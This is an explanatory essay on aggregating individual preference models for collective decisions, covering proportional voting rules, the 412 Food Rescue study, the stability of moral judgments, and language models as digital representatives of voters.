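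This standard is easier to meet than a proportional share of disputes, because it also counts the pairs on which everyone agrees. In the table above, when the groups are 120 degrees apart, the ordinary average gives the 30% minority only 21% of the disputes but matches the minority's preference on 47% of all pairs, so it meets the standard. The average fails only when the groups are more than about 146 degrees apart.

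Baharav and colleagues compared five methods on the Moral Machine data, a set of kidney-allocation judgments and the food charity's data. The voters in each dataset were fairly alike, and every method easily met the standard. The methods performed differently only after the researchers selected subsets with more disagreement, where the angular mean did much better than the ordinary average. In these three applications, averaging probably did little harm by this measure, though a small group could still have lost most of the disputes it cared about.

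*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) also points out that a single linear model cannot produce some rankings, however its weights are chosen, because it orders alternatives along one direction. If b lies exactly halfway between a and c on every feature, the model can rank them a, b, c or c, b, a, but it can never put b, the compromise, first. The best method in the high-disagreement tests keeps the individual models and can produce rankings that no single linear model can.

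### Giving minorities a share of the decisions

A system that keeps the individual models can still leave a minority with nothing if it holds a separate majority vote on each decision. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* gives the example of a fixed bloc of 51% of voters that wins 100% of the decisions. The paper studies voting rules that take earlier or later decisions into account, so that a group's share of successes over the whole sequence reflects its size. In the paper's setting, voters approve one or more alternatives in each round instead of ranking them all.

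Sequential Phragmén, based on a nineteenth-century method for electing the Swedish parliament, makes decisions one at a time. Each decision creates one unit of "load", which the rule divides among voters who approve the chosen alternative. The rule picks the alternative that keeps the highest of any voter's total load as low as possible, so voters who have won little so far get priority.

Suppose seven volunteers always want the food to go to a large organisation and three always want a small one. In the first round, choosing the large organisation would add a load of 1/7 to each of its supporters, and choosing the small one would add 1/3 to each of its supporters, so the large one wins. It wins again in the second round, which brings each of its supporters' loads to 2/7. A third win would raise that to 3/7, which is more than 1/3, so the small organisation gets the food in the third round.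 After ten donations, the large organisations have received seven and the small ones three.

The other two rules need more information in advance. The method of equal shares requires the total number of decisions, which sets the price that supporters pay for each one. Proportional approval voting chooses the entire sequence at once. A voter who approves *k* of the decisions contributes 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k to the total score, so the first approved decision adds 1 and the tenth adds 1/10.

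| Rule | What it must know in advance | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential Phragmén | Nothing | A proportional number of decisions that at least one group member approves, even if the group agrees only some of the time |
| Equal shares | The number of decisions | At least one member who approves a proportional number of decisions, if the group agrees every time |
| Proportional approval voting | All the alternatives and votes | At least one member who approves a proportional number of decisions, even if the group agrees only some of the time |

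If 30% of the voters agree in 50 of 100 rounds, Sequential Phragmén guarantees at least 15 decisions that someone in the group approves. Different members may approve each time, so no single member is guaranteed 15. Sequential Phragmén is the easiest of the three rules for the food charity to use, because the charity does not know tomorrow's donations.

The researchers tested the rules on Moral Machine data, with 197 countries as voters. They fitted a Plackett–Luce model to each country's answers and generated 100 rounds with 100 alternatives each. In each round, every country approved its predicted favourite. For comparison, they trained one combined model on 100 answers from each country.

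The combined model made the same decision as ordinary approval voting, which picks the alternative with the most supporters, in 84% of the rounds. Five rules that aim at proportionality, including the three above, agreed with the combined model less often. They also spread approved decisions more equally among the countries and left the countries near the bottom better off. Training the combined model on equal amounts of data from every country did not produce a proportional compromise.

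To bring out such differences, the researchers drew the alternatives from the 500 that the countries ranked most differently, because the country models mostly agreed on randomly chosen dilemmas. They also trained the combined model on pooled answers rather than averaging separate models. Treating countries as voters gives a small country as much weight as a large one and ignores disagreement within each country.

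Real ballots offer some evidence on whether proportionality lowers voters' average satisfaction. The researchers applied the rules to votes from recent elections in California and Colorado, where each person votes on many offices and ballot measures at once. Proportional approval voting distributed successes more equally among voters than choosing the most popular option on each issue, and average satisfaction was almost unchanged.

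Proportional rules do not remove the incentive to answer strategically, since no proportional rule in this setting can be fully strategyproof. They are also slower than using a single model. As a compromise, Noothigattu and colleagues suggest summarising the voters with a few models instead of one. This could preserve large blocs of opinion, but their theorem would no longer apply, and they leave open how to combine the models.

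A rule that takes past decisions into account may also decide identical cases differently. Few people would object if two similar donations went to different kinds of organisation because one group of volunteers had lost earlier votes, but many would object if two cars in the same situation spared different people for that reason. A fixed summary model such as the angular mean avoids this, which is a reason to prefer it for crashes and Sequential Phragmén for food.

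## What happened when a food charity tried it?

Lee and colleagues spent a year building a virtual democracy with 412 Food Rescue. When they replayed five months of past donations, the voter models' choices would have spread the food more evenly than the charity's dispatchers had and sent more of it to poor neighbourhoods, without longer drives. The charity does not appear to have used the system in its daily work, though it later adopted a simpler ranking tool that involves no voting.

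### Who took part

At the time, 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations, though nobody had planned this. Dispatchers phoned one recipient after another until someone accepted the donation, and relied on experience to decide whom to call first (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2020, *Improving Efficiency of Volunteer-Based Food Rescue Operations*). With more than 100 donations to place on a busy day, they tended to remember the organisations they had served recently. The charity wanted to lighten the dispatchers' workload and share the food more fairly, but its staff were unsure how to balance need against distance.

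The charity invited donors, recipients and volunteers by email, and all the employees who oversaw the matching also took part. The study began with 23 participants: three employees, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (one of them a couple who answered together) and six donors. Fifteen completed all four sessions, including all three employees but only two of the donors. Participants received $10 an hour.

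All but one of the participants were white, and 14 of the 16 who answered a survey about their background had at least a bachelor's degree. The people who eat the food had no models of their own. Lee and colleagues explain that these people rarely know how the food reaches them and that the charity had no contact details for them, so the staff of pantries and shelters spoke on their behalf. Kahng (2021), who worked on the project, says in his doctoral thesis, *Computational Perspectives on Democracy*, that later work should fill this gap.

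### Two models for each person

The features came from earlier interviews with people involved in the charity, which Lee, Kim and Lizarondo reported in *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services* (2017). The researchers kept the considerations that people had mentioned most often and that reliable data could measure. There were eight. Besides travel time, the number of clients, the local poverty rate and the weeks since the last donation, they were:

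- the median income in the clients' neighbourhood
- access to healthy food there
- the number of donations the organisation received in the past three months
- whether the food was common, such as bread, or uncommon, such as meat

The researchers left out an organisation's type and address, because these might suggest its clients' race, gender or age and prompt biased answers.

In the first session, each participant answered 40 to 50 randomly generated comparisons while thinking aloud. In the second, they wrote their scoring rules, tried them on a few comparisons and adjusted them. Thirteen people then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons so that the researchers could retrain each person's learned model.

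Writing a rule made some people notice their own inconsistencies. One volunteer had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and decided while writing the rule that size should not matter. The volunteer could then check that principle against particular cases in the further comparisons.

The two methods could also bring out different priorities in the same person. The comparisons reminded one employee of the charity's daily operations, so she focused on travel time. When she wrote her rule, she gave more weight to income and poverty. She eventually chose the learned model because she thought travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. Many participants found the comparisons emotional because they pictured real organisations, while one volunteer called writing a rule "robotic".

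### Which model people chose

Before the third session, every participant answered the same 50 new comparisons. A researcher then showed each person graphs of their two models, labelled only X and Y, and went through every case where the models disagreed with each other or with the person's answer. Participants learned which model was which only after choosing the one that represented them better. Ten chose the learned model and five chose the written rule.

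One employee did not answer the test questions, so the accuracy figures cover 14 people. Averaged by group, they are:

| Group | People tested | Learned model | Written rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 2 | 92% | 77% |
| Recipient organisations | 5 | 85% | 78% |
| Volunteers | 5 | 77% | 82% |
| Donors | 2 | 82% | 68% |
| Everyone | 14 | 83% | 78% |

The learned model was more accurate for ten people and the written rule for three, with one tie. Only half of the learned models reached 90% accuracy, so the project's round figure of 90% describes the better half of the models rather than the average. The comparison favoured the learned models, because many participants had retrained theirs after writing their rules. With 50 questions per person, each score has a standard error of about five percentage points, so small differences between scores could be due to chance.

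Some of the gaps were large. One volunteer's learned model predicted 56% of the answers, little better than guessing, while the rule that person wrote predicted 80%. Lee and colleagues noticed that learned models tended to do badly when people said they had applied their rules inconsistently.

Four of the five people who chose written rules felt that the rules weighed the features better. A learned model might, for example, keep adding points as an organisation grew, even though the participant disagreed. The fifth, who directed a shelter and food pantry, chose his written rule although it predicted only 76% of his answers and the learned model predicted 90%. He thought that a policy should follow from principles, and he did not trust his case-by-case answers, which the accuracy test used as its standard.

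Several participants preferred medium-sized organisations, which a linear model cannot represent. The researchers tried curved functions, decision trees and neural networks, but the linear models gave the best overall accuracy. Kahng attributes this to the small amount of data. He suggests also asking people how strong each preference is, which could make the answers more informative and consistent.

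### How much each vote counted

Lee and colleagues let the participants decide how to divide the voting power. Five people discussed the question at an early workshop, and the researchers put it to the others in the final session. All but one thought that a person's influence should depend on their role. The system used the average of their proposals and split each group's share equally among its members:

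| Group | Models | Share of the vote | Votes per model, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 3 | 46% | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24% | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8 |

Thirteen of 15 participants gave the employees the most weight, because the employees run the operation and know all of it. Fourteen put the donors last or tied for last, and the donors agreed, since their involvement ends when the food leaves the building.

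One employee's model therefore counted as much as the models of about five people from recipient organisations or eight donors. In a choice between two recipients, the three employees and any two people from recipient organisations could outvote the other 18 participants. The participants had approved of unequal votes, but the group that set the weights was small and had volunteered for the task.

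Lee and colleagues think that nobody could gain much by answering dishonestly, because each person's model affects many unpredictable decisions, and only indirectly. This argument is less convincing for recipient organisations. An organisation's size and neighbourhood change little between donations, so the manager of a large pantry could repeatedly improve its chances by giving answers that favour large organisations, although the gain would be limited because a single model has little weight.

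The system combined the weighted votes with the Borda count, which the researchers chose because it is simple and tolerates prediction errors. Five participants liked that it gives every organisation a score, and four described it as democratic. Three had trouble thinking of an alternative, so their approval is weak evidence of how Borda compares with other rules. Kahng also points out that the staff may have appreciated the well-designed screen more than the voting rule.

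The choice of voting rule may not have mattered much with these voters, since the five methods that Baharav and colleagues compared gave nearly the same results on the charity's data. They analysed 19 models with equal votes, and the angle between two participants' weights averaged 62 degrees. Judging by their figures, the least satisfied voter would agree with the collective ranking on about 58% of randomly generated pairs, not far above the 50% expected from a random ranking.

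### Explaining a recommendation

For each donation, the dispatcher's screen listed the twelve highest-ranked organisations and gave three kinds of explanation:

- **The Borda score**, shown against the maximum possible score, gave an idea of how much the voters agreed.
- **The average rank from each group** showed, for example, whether volunteers liked a recipient more than the employees did.
- **Yellow highlighting** marked any feature on which the organisation was in the top 10% of recipients, such as a high poverty rate.

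The group ranks fully account for the score. Suppose 100 organisations are eligible, and a pantry's average rank is 10th among the employees, 20th among recipient organisations, 30th among volunteers and 40th among donors. With the groups' voting shares, its overall average rank is

0.46 × 10 + 0.24 × 20 + 0.19 × 30 + 0.11 × 40 = 19.5

This gives the pantry an average Borda score of 100 − 19.5 = 80.5 out of a possible 99. A dispatcher can see from these numbers which groups raised or lowered the result.

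The highlighting is a looser explanation because it depends on how unusual the organisation is, not on how much weight the voters gave the feature. A pantry with very many clients would have its size highlighted even if the voters disagreed about whether size is an advantage.

Participants tried the screen on a researcher's laptop and chose recipients for sample donations. Almost all were glad that a person would make the final choice. One employee said a dispatcher might know that a certain organisation "loves peaches", something a computer would never know. Others hoped that the ranking would reduce favouritism by dispatchers.

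Seven people asked to see each group's first choice as well, because the top twelve often included none of those first choices. This can happen when the Borda count favours compromises. The same employee said she would not base a decision on the group ranks alone but might use them to break a tie.

### Replaying five months of donations

Lee and colleagues compared the system with human dispatchers on 1,760 donations that the charity had received from 169 donors between March and August 2018. They used all 23 voter models, including those of the eight people who had left early. For each donation, the researchers removed organisations that were closed or could not take that type of food, then used the models to simulate a vote on the rest.

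| Measure | Dispatchers | Voter models |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per recipient | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one recipient | 59 | 20 |
| Share going to the least-served half of recipients | about 5% | about 20% |
| Gini index of donations | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median income in the recipient's area | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Food access (0 = normal, 2 = extremely low) | 1.06 | 1.15 |
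| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The Gini index measures inequality, from 0 if every recipient gets the same number of donations to 100 if one recipient gets them all. Choosing recipients at random gave an index of 32, so the voter models came fairly close to an even spread while also favouring poorer areas. The recipients chosen by the dispatchers had roughly the same poverty rates as recipients as a whole, as they would if chosen at random.

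The replay probably overstates the improvement a dispatcher would see. Recipients sometimes refuse food, which the dispatchers' record reflects but the replay did not model. A recommendation also helps only if a volunteer agrees to make the trip. In Shi and colleagues' data from March 2018 to May 2019, nobody claimed 672 of 4,574 deliveries, or about 15%.

The replay also cannot show how much of the improvement came from voting. Two of the features record how recently and how often an organisation has received food, and almost any formula that used them to favour neglected organisations would spread donations more evenly. Lee and colleagues compared their system with dispatchers and with random choice, but not with a simple formula based on distance and the time since the last donation.

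### What participants thought

All the participants said involving several groups made the algorithm and the charity seem fairer and more trustworthy. One volunteer called it "certainly more fair than somebody sitting at a desk". Another had doubted that an algorithm could handle such complicated decisions, but trusted it "wholeheartedly" after seeing the two models' predictions. Eight people came to see the charity more favourably or sympathetically, some because they had experienced how hard the choices were.

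Comparing models also changed the employees' views of one another and of the volunteers. They learned that some employees favoured medium-sized organisations and others favoured large ones. They had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but some volunteers cared just as much about need. One employee wondered whether she had been hearing mainly from the people who complained.

The same openness reduced one volunteer's trust in the charity. She cared most about food access, income and poverty, and saw that the employees gave these less weight than travel time and the last donation. She also doubted whether everyone had put as much effort into their models as she had. She still considered the algorithm fair, but was glad that a person would oversee it.

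The small group interviewed found the process acceptable, but the researchers who interviewed them had also built the system. One donor said he considered the algorithm fair partly because he had come to know and trust the researchers. In a larger system, not everyone could get to know them personally.

*What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) makes the more basic objection that collecting and combining individual preferences is not enough for democratic control of an algorithm. Participants at the charity could say which of two recipients should get a donation, but they could not use the comparisons to propose another remedy, such as recruiting drivers for neglected neighbourhoods.

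### Did dispatchers use it?

The researchers connected the software to the charity's record system, where it produced recommendations in about five seconds. In 2019 they said their next step was to deploy it. A year later, Shi and colleagues, who included Leah Lizarondo of 412 Food Rescue, wrote that dispatchers still relied on experience to choose whom to call. Kahng repeated the deployment plan in a 2021 thesis, and Procaccia presented the results of the historical replay in a 2026 lecture. None of these sources reports daily use of the software.

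Dispatchers did get a different tool, called Suggested Nonprofits. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* describes it as a feature of the software that 412 Food Rescue and its partner charities use. The tool grew out of research with Jonathan Lynn and Min Kyung Lee, first author of the voting study. It removes organisations that are closed or cannot take the food, then ranks the others higher if they are close to the donor or have not received food for a while. The account does not mention voter models or stakeholder votes.

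Distance and time since the last donation are also the two factors that the charity's employees weighted most heavily in the voting study. The new tool leaves out neighbourhood need, although all the participants favoured poorer areas and areas with worse access to food. Food Rescue Hero says that data on food insecurity are missing for some of the areas where its partners work, so using the data would help some charities more than others.

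Food Rescue Hero (2024) reports that organisations that used to receive few donations were getting more a few months after the tool became widely available. It gives no figures, so nobody can compare the effect with the voting system's results in the replay. The lead dispatch coordinator at 412 Food Rescue called the tool "extremely helpful" for spreading donations and training new employees.

The charity has been willing to adopt software from researchers. *RescueLens* (2025) describes a language-model tool, officially launched there in May 2025, that sorts volunteers' feedback every day. The sources do not explain why the voting system went no further, but the work involved may be one reason. Each participant who completed the study spent at least four hours in individual sessions, and every other charity using the software would have needed to recruit its own voters. By contrast, a formula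 based on distance and past donations needs only records that the charities already keep.

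## Do people's answers to hypothetical choices show what they want?

A voter model is useful only if the person's preferences last from the questionnaire to the real decision, but some of the food charity's participants changed their priorities while still answering. Experiments on kidney allocation suggest that people's answers are very stable when they find one option clearly better, and much less stable when the choice is close.

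### The same question, up to twenty times

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people recruited online which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 comparisons per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Most comparisons were random, but six appeared in every session. The researchers meant three of these to be easy and three to divide opinion, and they shuffled the patients and features to make the repeats harder to notice.

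The larger of their two studies recruited 82 people and showed each repeated pair twice per session. The results cover the 52 people who answered at least half of the questions. This was one of the divisive pairs:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 10 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 1 | 0 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 |
| Weekly hours of work afterwards | 20 | 40 |
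| Weight | Underweight | Obese |

People chose patient A in 52.9% of their answers. On average, each person gave their more frequent answer 86.4% of the time. The figures for the other two divisive pairs were 85.8% and 87.9%, against at least 99% for the easy pairs. Only five of the 52 people never changed their answer to any of the six pairs, and for each divisive pair, fewer than half gave the same answer every time. The later study of more than 400 people found a similar range.

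People switched more often when their fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores, as a random utility model predicts. The number of differences between the patients did not explain much, since one of the easy pairs also differed on all five features. Haste does not seem to be the cause either. People had to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases. They also took longer over their unusual answers, averaging 13.7 seconds against 9.1 for the pair above.

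Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions on all 5.76 million possible pairs. Two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of the pairs, and models of two different people agreed on 73.4%. Sixty answers are too few to determine a model exactly, so the researchers simulated people who applied one fixed rule without error. Models from two sessions with the same simulated person agreed on 88.6% of the pairs.

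Boerstler and colleagues conclude that people change how they decide from session to session. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because someone with fixed weights and some noise in each answer would also fall short of 88.6%. The small gap between people's agreement with themselves and their agreement with others is also misleading, because the researchers fitted the models used to compare different people to all of each person's sessions. This made those models less noisy than the single-session ones.

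### How accurate can a voter model be?

Suppose a person gives their usual answer to a question with probability *s*. The best possible prediction is the usual answer, which is right with probability *s*, so no model can expect to predict more than 86% of the answers to a pair on which *s* is 0.86. The ceiling for a whole test is the average of *s* over its questions. If a fifth of the pairs are divisive and the rest are easy, it is

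0.2 × 0.86 + 0.8 × 0.99 = 96.4%

A test of divisive pairs alone has a ceiling of 86%. The true ceilings are slightly lower, because counting a person's more frequent answer overstates their stability. Someone who answered the same question 20 times by tossing a coin would appear about 59% stable on average.

An organiser can estimate the ceiling by asking some questions twice. The two answers match with probability *s*² + (1 − *s*)², which is 76% when *s* is 0.86. A model with 83% accuracy, the average at the food charity, would predict a person's next answer to such questions better than their previous answer would, but 83% would be a poor score on easy questions.

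How much the remaining errors matter depends on why the answers vary. If a person has a settled view and sometimes slips, a model can represent that view perfectly and still miss 14% of the answers. If the view has changed since the questionnaire, the model is out of date. Some people may have no view on a close case until somebody asks, so the model has no existing view to represent, but the system still counts its prediction as a vote.

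### How people reason about a kidney

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* The participants imagined that they were helping a hospital committee write its rules for allocating kidneys. They said which facts about a patient should count, then chose between the patients in three pairs and explained their choices. Two of the pairs, including the one in the table, came from the stability experiment.

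Half of the interviewees used thresholds or other rules that a plain weighted sum cannot represent. One considered whether a patient had dependents but not how many, because the suffering was already enormous if one child lost a parent. Several gave weight to waiting time only once it reached about five years, after the researchers told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Two thought child dependents mattered only if the children, or the patient, were young. Another compared years of life first and considered dependents only if those were close.

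Suppose someone treats having any dependents as worth ten extra years of life, however many dependents there are. A linear model might settle on five years per dependent and get two kinds of case wrong:

- One patient has two dependents, and another has one but would gain four more years. The model chooses the patient with two dependents, but this person would choose the other.
- One patient has one dependent, and another has none but would gain seven more years. The model chooses the patient without dependents, but this person would choose the other.

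Such mistakes may have little effect on average accuracy, since the two-stage model, which allows for thresholds, was hardly more accurate than the linear one. But a model fitted only to people's choices leaves out their reasons. Some interviewees counted heavy drinking against a patient because it might damage the new kidney, and others because they held the patient responsible for the illness. The two groups could give identical answers in a survey and then disagree about a patient who had stopped drinking.

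Four interviewees changed their minds as they talked. One first said working hours should not matter, then used them as a sign of how good the patient's life would be after the transplant. Six were unsure of their judgments, and some wanted more information about the patients. A person who fills in the missing facts differently on different days will give different answers even if their values stay the same.

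Twenty people and three pairs are too few to show how common any of these habits is. The reasons people give may also differ from their actual reasons.

### Options that someone else has fixed

Even a stable answer is only a choice among the options offered. In *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, Robertson and Salehi study San Francisco's public schools, which began assigning pupils by algorithm in 2011. Families ranked as many of the 72 elementary schools as they liked, and the algorithm satisfied those rankings as efficiently as the available places allowed. The district hoped for more diverse classrooms and fairer access to good schools. By 2018 segregation had worsened, and the school board voted to redesign the system.

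Robertson and Salehi dispute three assumptions behind it. The first is that each family already has fixed preferences. Parents formed their preferences through time-consuming school tours and conversations with other parents. White, well-off parents said their peers strongly preferred the same few schools.

The second assumption is that a ranking expresses everything a family needs. A parent without a car may rank a nearby school first because no school bus runs to a better one. A voter model fitted to that ranking would treat distance as a preference, and would still choose the nearby school after the district added a bus. A council of African American parents wanted the district to create strong programmes in poorly resourced neighbourhoods, which parents could not request by ranking existing schools.

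The third is that satisfying everyone's preferences is best for the group. If every child had got their first choice, the schools would still have been heavily segregated.

This last point applies less directly to virtual democracy. The San Francisco families ranked schools for their own children, whereas the food charity asked participants what would be right for others. Robertson and Salehi accept that collecting preferences can build trust where participants have fairly equal power and resources. But the point about fixed options applies fully, because a voter model can only rank the alternatives the system gives it.

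The choice of features also affects the answers, because people infer missing facts from the ones they are given. Interviewees in the kidney study took years on the waiting list to indicate urgency, suffering so far, or a place in a fair queue. A learned weight on waiting time mixes these meanings. If the designers later added a direct measure of urgency and kept the old weight, the system would count urgency twice.

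Adding a feature can also do harm. In *Why the moral machine is a monster*, Jaques (2019) argues that people who must choose between two victims will base their choice on any difference they see. If the only difference is that one is a doctor and the other is homeless, the question implies that occupation matters and encourages people to answer from prejudice.

### Objections to crowdsourced moral judgments

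Jaques's main objection, that "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy", would remain even if the designers removed every such feature. A choice that seems right in one crash may be terrible as a rule. Many people would swerve to save a baby even if it meant hitting an elderly person. If every car followed that rule, elderly people could no longer safely cross a supermarket car park. If cars always swerved onto the pavement to avoid people in the road, pedestrians would be safer walking in the road. A rule that spares only those who cross legally would in effect punish jaywalking with death.

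Asking about whole policies also lets people consider options that a dilemma excludes, such as guardrails, better-placed crossings and clearer sightlines. Flanigan and Si give this objection some mathematical support by proving that single comparisons cannot reveal certain priorities. But the objection applies more to the question than to the vote, since an organiser could describe the consequences of several rules and ask people to compare those.

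Even if the question is good, a majority can still prefer something wrong. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) argues against Noothigattu and colleagues that people's preferences are facts about what they favour, and that adding up such facts cannot establish what a car ought to do.

Etienne (2020), in *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*, warns against using the Moral Machine to set moral rules. According to a summary by Rigley (2022), Etienne argues that the website's visitors were unusually keen on technology and gave first reactions instead of reasoned judgments. Etienne writes that "aggregating individual uninformed beliefs does not produce any common reasoned knowledge", and adds that people settle moral questions by reasoning and debate, not by votes. That last claim is too strong, because parliaments and referendums often settle moral questions by vote. But they usually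 do so after a public debate, which the website did not include.

Dumouchel (2019), in *Philosophy and the Politics of Moral Machines*, describes the Moral Machine experiment as essentially a market survey of whether the public will accept a dangerous technology. Some of the experiment's creators have described it similarly. Jean-François Bonnefon told Libération (2017) that the team wanted to anticipate public outrage over accidents, not to press legislators to follow the survey. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) reports that Edmond Awad also called the original purpose purely descriptive. Yet Awad co-wrote the paper by Noothigattu and colleagues, which used the same data to build a system for making decisions.

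Measuring public opinion is useful in practice even if it has no moral authority. *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out* points out that the best moral program does no good if people dislike its ethics and refuse to use the machine. This justifies finding out what people would reject, but not doing whatever most of them prefer.

### Replies from the method's authors

In Noothigattu and colleagues' system, the law takes precedence over the vote. If the law forbade choosing victims by age or occupation, the designers would have to remove those features before any vote, and the most offensive results would disappear. But a rule about swerving onto the pavement uses no forbidden feature, so legal limits do not address Jaques's point about policies.

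The researchers also only claim that their system can make credible decisions. Philosophers have not settled the matter, so a critic who rejects the vote still has to say who should decide.

Conitzer and colleagues respond to the problem of unreliable answers by arguing that individual mistakes cancel out. This argument works if everyone is about equally likely to make a mistake. In the kidney pair above, 52.9% of answers favored patient A. If everyone departed from their usual answer 13.6% of the time, about 54% of people must usually have chosen A, so the mistakes would have shrunk the majority without reversing it.

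Uneven slips can reverse it. Suppose that people who usually choose A slip 5% of the time and people who usually choose B slip 20% of the time. Patient A would then win 52.9% of the answers in an electorate where only 44% usually choose A:

0.44 × 0.95 + 0.56 × 0.20 ≈ 0.53

The average rate of slips would be almost the same in both cases, so an organiser needs repeated answers from each person to tell the two cases apart.

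One could also reply that a real system would ask informed people who answer carefully, such as the patients and surgeons whom Freedman and colleagues wanted to consult. The food charity's participants knew the work and spent hours on their answers, unlike most visitors to a website. Boerstler and colleagues acknowledge that doctors or patients might be more or less stable than their respondents, who had no stake in the decisions. But people with a stake change their minds too. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) reports that in one project on allocating resources, many stakeholders had very different priorities by the end of the questions. Someone might at first want resources nearby, then wonder whether poverty should count, because other people might care about it.

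### What might make the answers more reliable

**Deliberation before answering.** If thinking about their reasons would change people's minds, it is better that this happens before the computer learns from their answers. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues suggest adding short interviews to surveys, or borrowing from citizens' assemblies, in which a selected group discusses an issue and looks for policies its members can agree on. Their interviews show that discussion can change opinions, but they did not question people again later to see whether the changes lasted. Having to defend a choice may also make people more committed to it. Many San Francisco parents who had struggled to rank schools later insisted that their list best reflected their child's interests.

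**Repeated questions.** Boerstler and colleagues think that a single survey can be enough when the choices are clear or the stakes are low, but that policies on matters as serious as kidneys should not rest on answers collected only once. If a person gives their usual answer 86% of the time and slips independently, the majority of three answers matches the usual one with probability

0.86³ + 3 × 0.86² × 0.14 ≈ 95%

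This triples the number of questions and does not help when someone's view is changing or evenly balanced. An organiser could instead repeat a few close comparisons on different days to see whose answers are unstable and how accurate the models could be.

**Inspecting and correcting the model.** People can object to a model only if they understand it, and a list of weights may not be enough. Most of the kidney interviewees felt that weighing features described their own thinking well, but they could say only which features mattered more, not by how much. The interviewees revealed more when they commented on particular cases. A system could therefore show people the decisions their model would make and ask which ones look wrong. The food charity's participants did something similar when they chose between their two models, and a third of them rejected the learned one. Nobody tested whether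 people's chosen models matched their judgments months later.

**An option to abstain.** A forced choice turns indecision into a vote. Boerstler and colleagues recommend modelling indecision, and one simple way to do this is to add a threshold τ to the random utility model. The voter chooses *x* or *z* only if its value on that occasion is higher by more than τ, and otherwise abstains. If *d* is the difference between the typical values, the probabilities are:

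- choosing *x*: Φ(*d* − τ)
- choosing *z*: Φ(−*d* − τ)
- abstaining: the remainder

With *d* = 0.5 and τ = 0.5, the voter chooses *x* 50% of the time and *z* 16% of the time, and abstains the other 34%. If the voter couldn't abstain, the model would record a preference for *x* 69% of the time.

A person may abstain because they are indifferent or because they are torn, so the questionnaire would have to include a question about the reason. Boerstler and colleagues warn that the choice of who gets the kidney matters to the patients even when a voter is indifferent. When many models abstain between the two leading options, the system could pass the decision to a person, such as the charity's dispatcher, instead of using the few remaining votes.

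## How well can a language model predict one person's vote?

The voter models in the car and food projects treat an alternative as a list of features that the designers chose in advance. A language model can compare proposals described in ordinary sentences, such as a city's plan for a night bus, without such a list. To predict one person's choice, it can use an interview, a record of past votes or a paragraph the person has written about themselves. Researchers call a language model that answers as one particular person a digital twin, or a digital representative when it takes part in a decision.

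A language model can produce a plausible answer on any subject, even without information about the person's view, because it fills the gaps with general patterns from its training data. It may therefore score well on a test by predicting what people usually think. A good test has to separate this from accuracy that comes from information about the individual.

The simplest way to build a representative is to put a few demographic facts, such as age, education and party, into the prompt (the text the model receives) and ask how the person would vote. Two people with the same facts then get the same ballot, apart from random variation. A richer prompt adds things the person has said, such as an interview transcript or hundreds of survey answers. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's internal weights until it reproduces a set of recorded answers. Those answers can come from other people, so a fine-tuned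 model may still have only demographic facts about a new voter.

### The first representatives

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* credits César Hidalgo with proposing augmented democracy in 2018. Parties offer voters fixed bundles of policies, partly because few people have time to judge every proposal. A personal software agent could let a citizen have a say on each proposal separately.

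In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025), Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed that an agent represents someone if the decision procedure gives an equivalent outcome when the agent takes that person's place. The agent may word its opinions differently as long as the outcome stays the same. They first presented the idea at a workshop in 2023, and they also showed that fine-tuning could produce agents for groups trying to find common ground. Kahng and colleagues apply a similar test of equivalent outcomes to voting rules.

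Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) first reported the experiment on Brazilian voters in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*. It also appears in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*. During the 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers compared pairs of proposals drawn from 67 in the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro, giving 8,719 answers, or about 33 each. The researchers fine-tuned six language models on half of the participants, then used them to predict the other half's choices from facts such as age, education and political leaning. The best model, LLaMA-2 7B, predicted 76.7% of the choices correctly, and the next three predicted 69% to 70%.

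The baseline was a party-line rule, under which left-wing voters always choose Lula's proposals and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. The language models beat this rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. When left-wing voters chose one of Lula's proposals, for example, the rule was right 71% of the time and every model at least 80%. The models were also right 65% to 77% of the time when both proposals came from the same candidate, where the rule makes no prediction.

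However, the party-line rule is an easy baseline to beat. Some proposals may appeal to nearly everyone, and a model that had learned only which ones are popular could beat the rule without telling individuals apart. The researchers estimate that the whole group's preferences have a retest reliability of 95%, but that figure does not show how consistent any one volunteer was.

The models helped more with estimating what the group wanted. The researchers scored each proposal by how often a random sample of participants chose it, then compared these scores with the full group's. Scores from a 5% sample, or about 13 people, explained roughly 30% of the variation in the full group's scores. Adding predicted answers for some of the other participants raised this to about 75%. With a 25% sample, the gain was only 7 to 10 percentage points.

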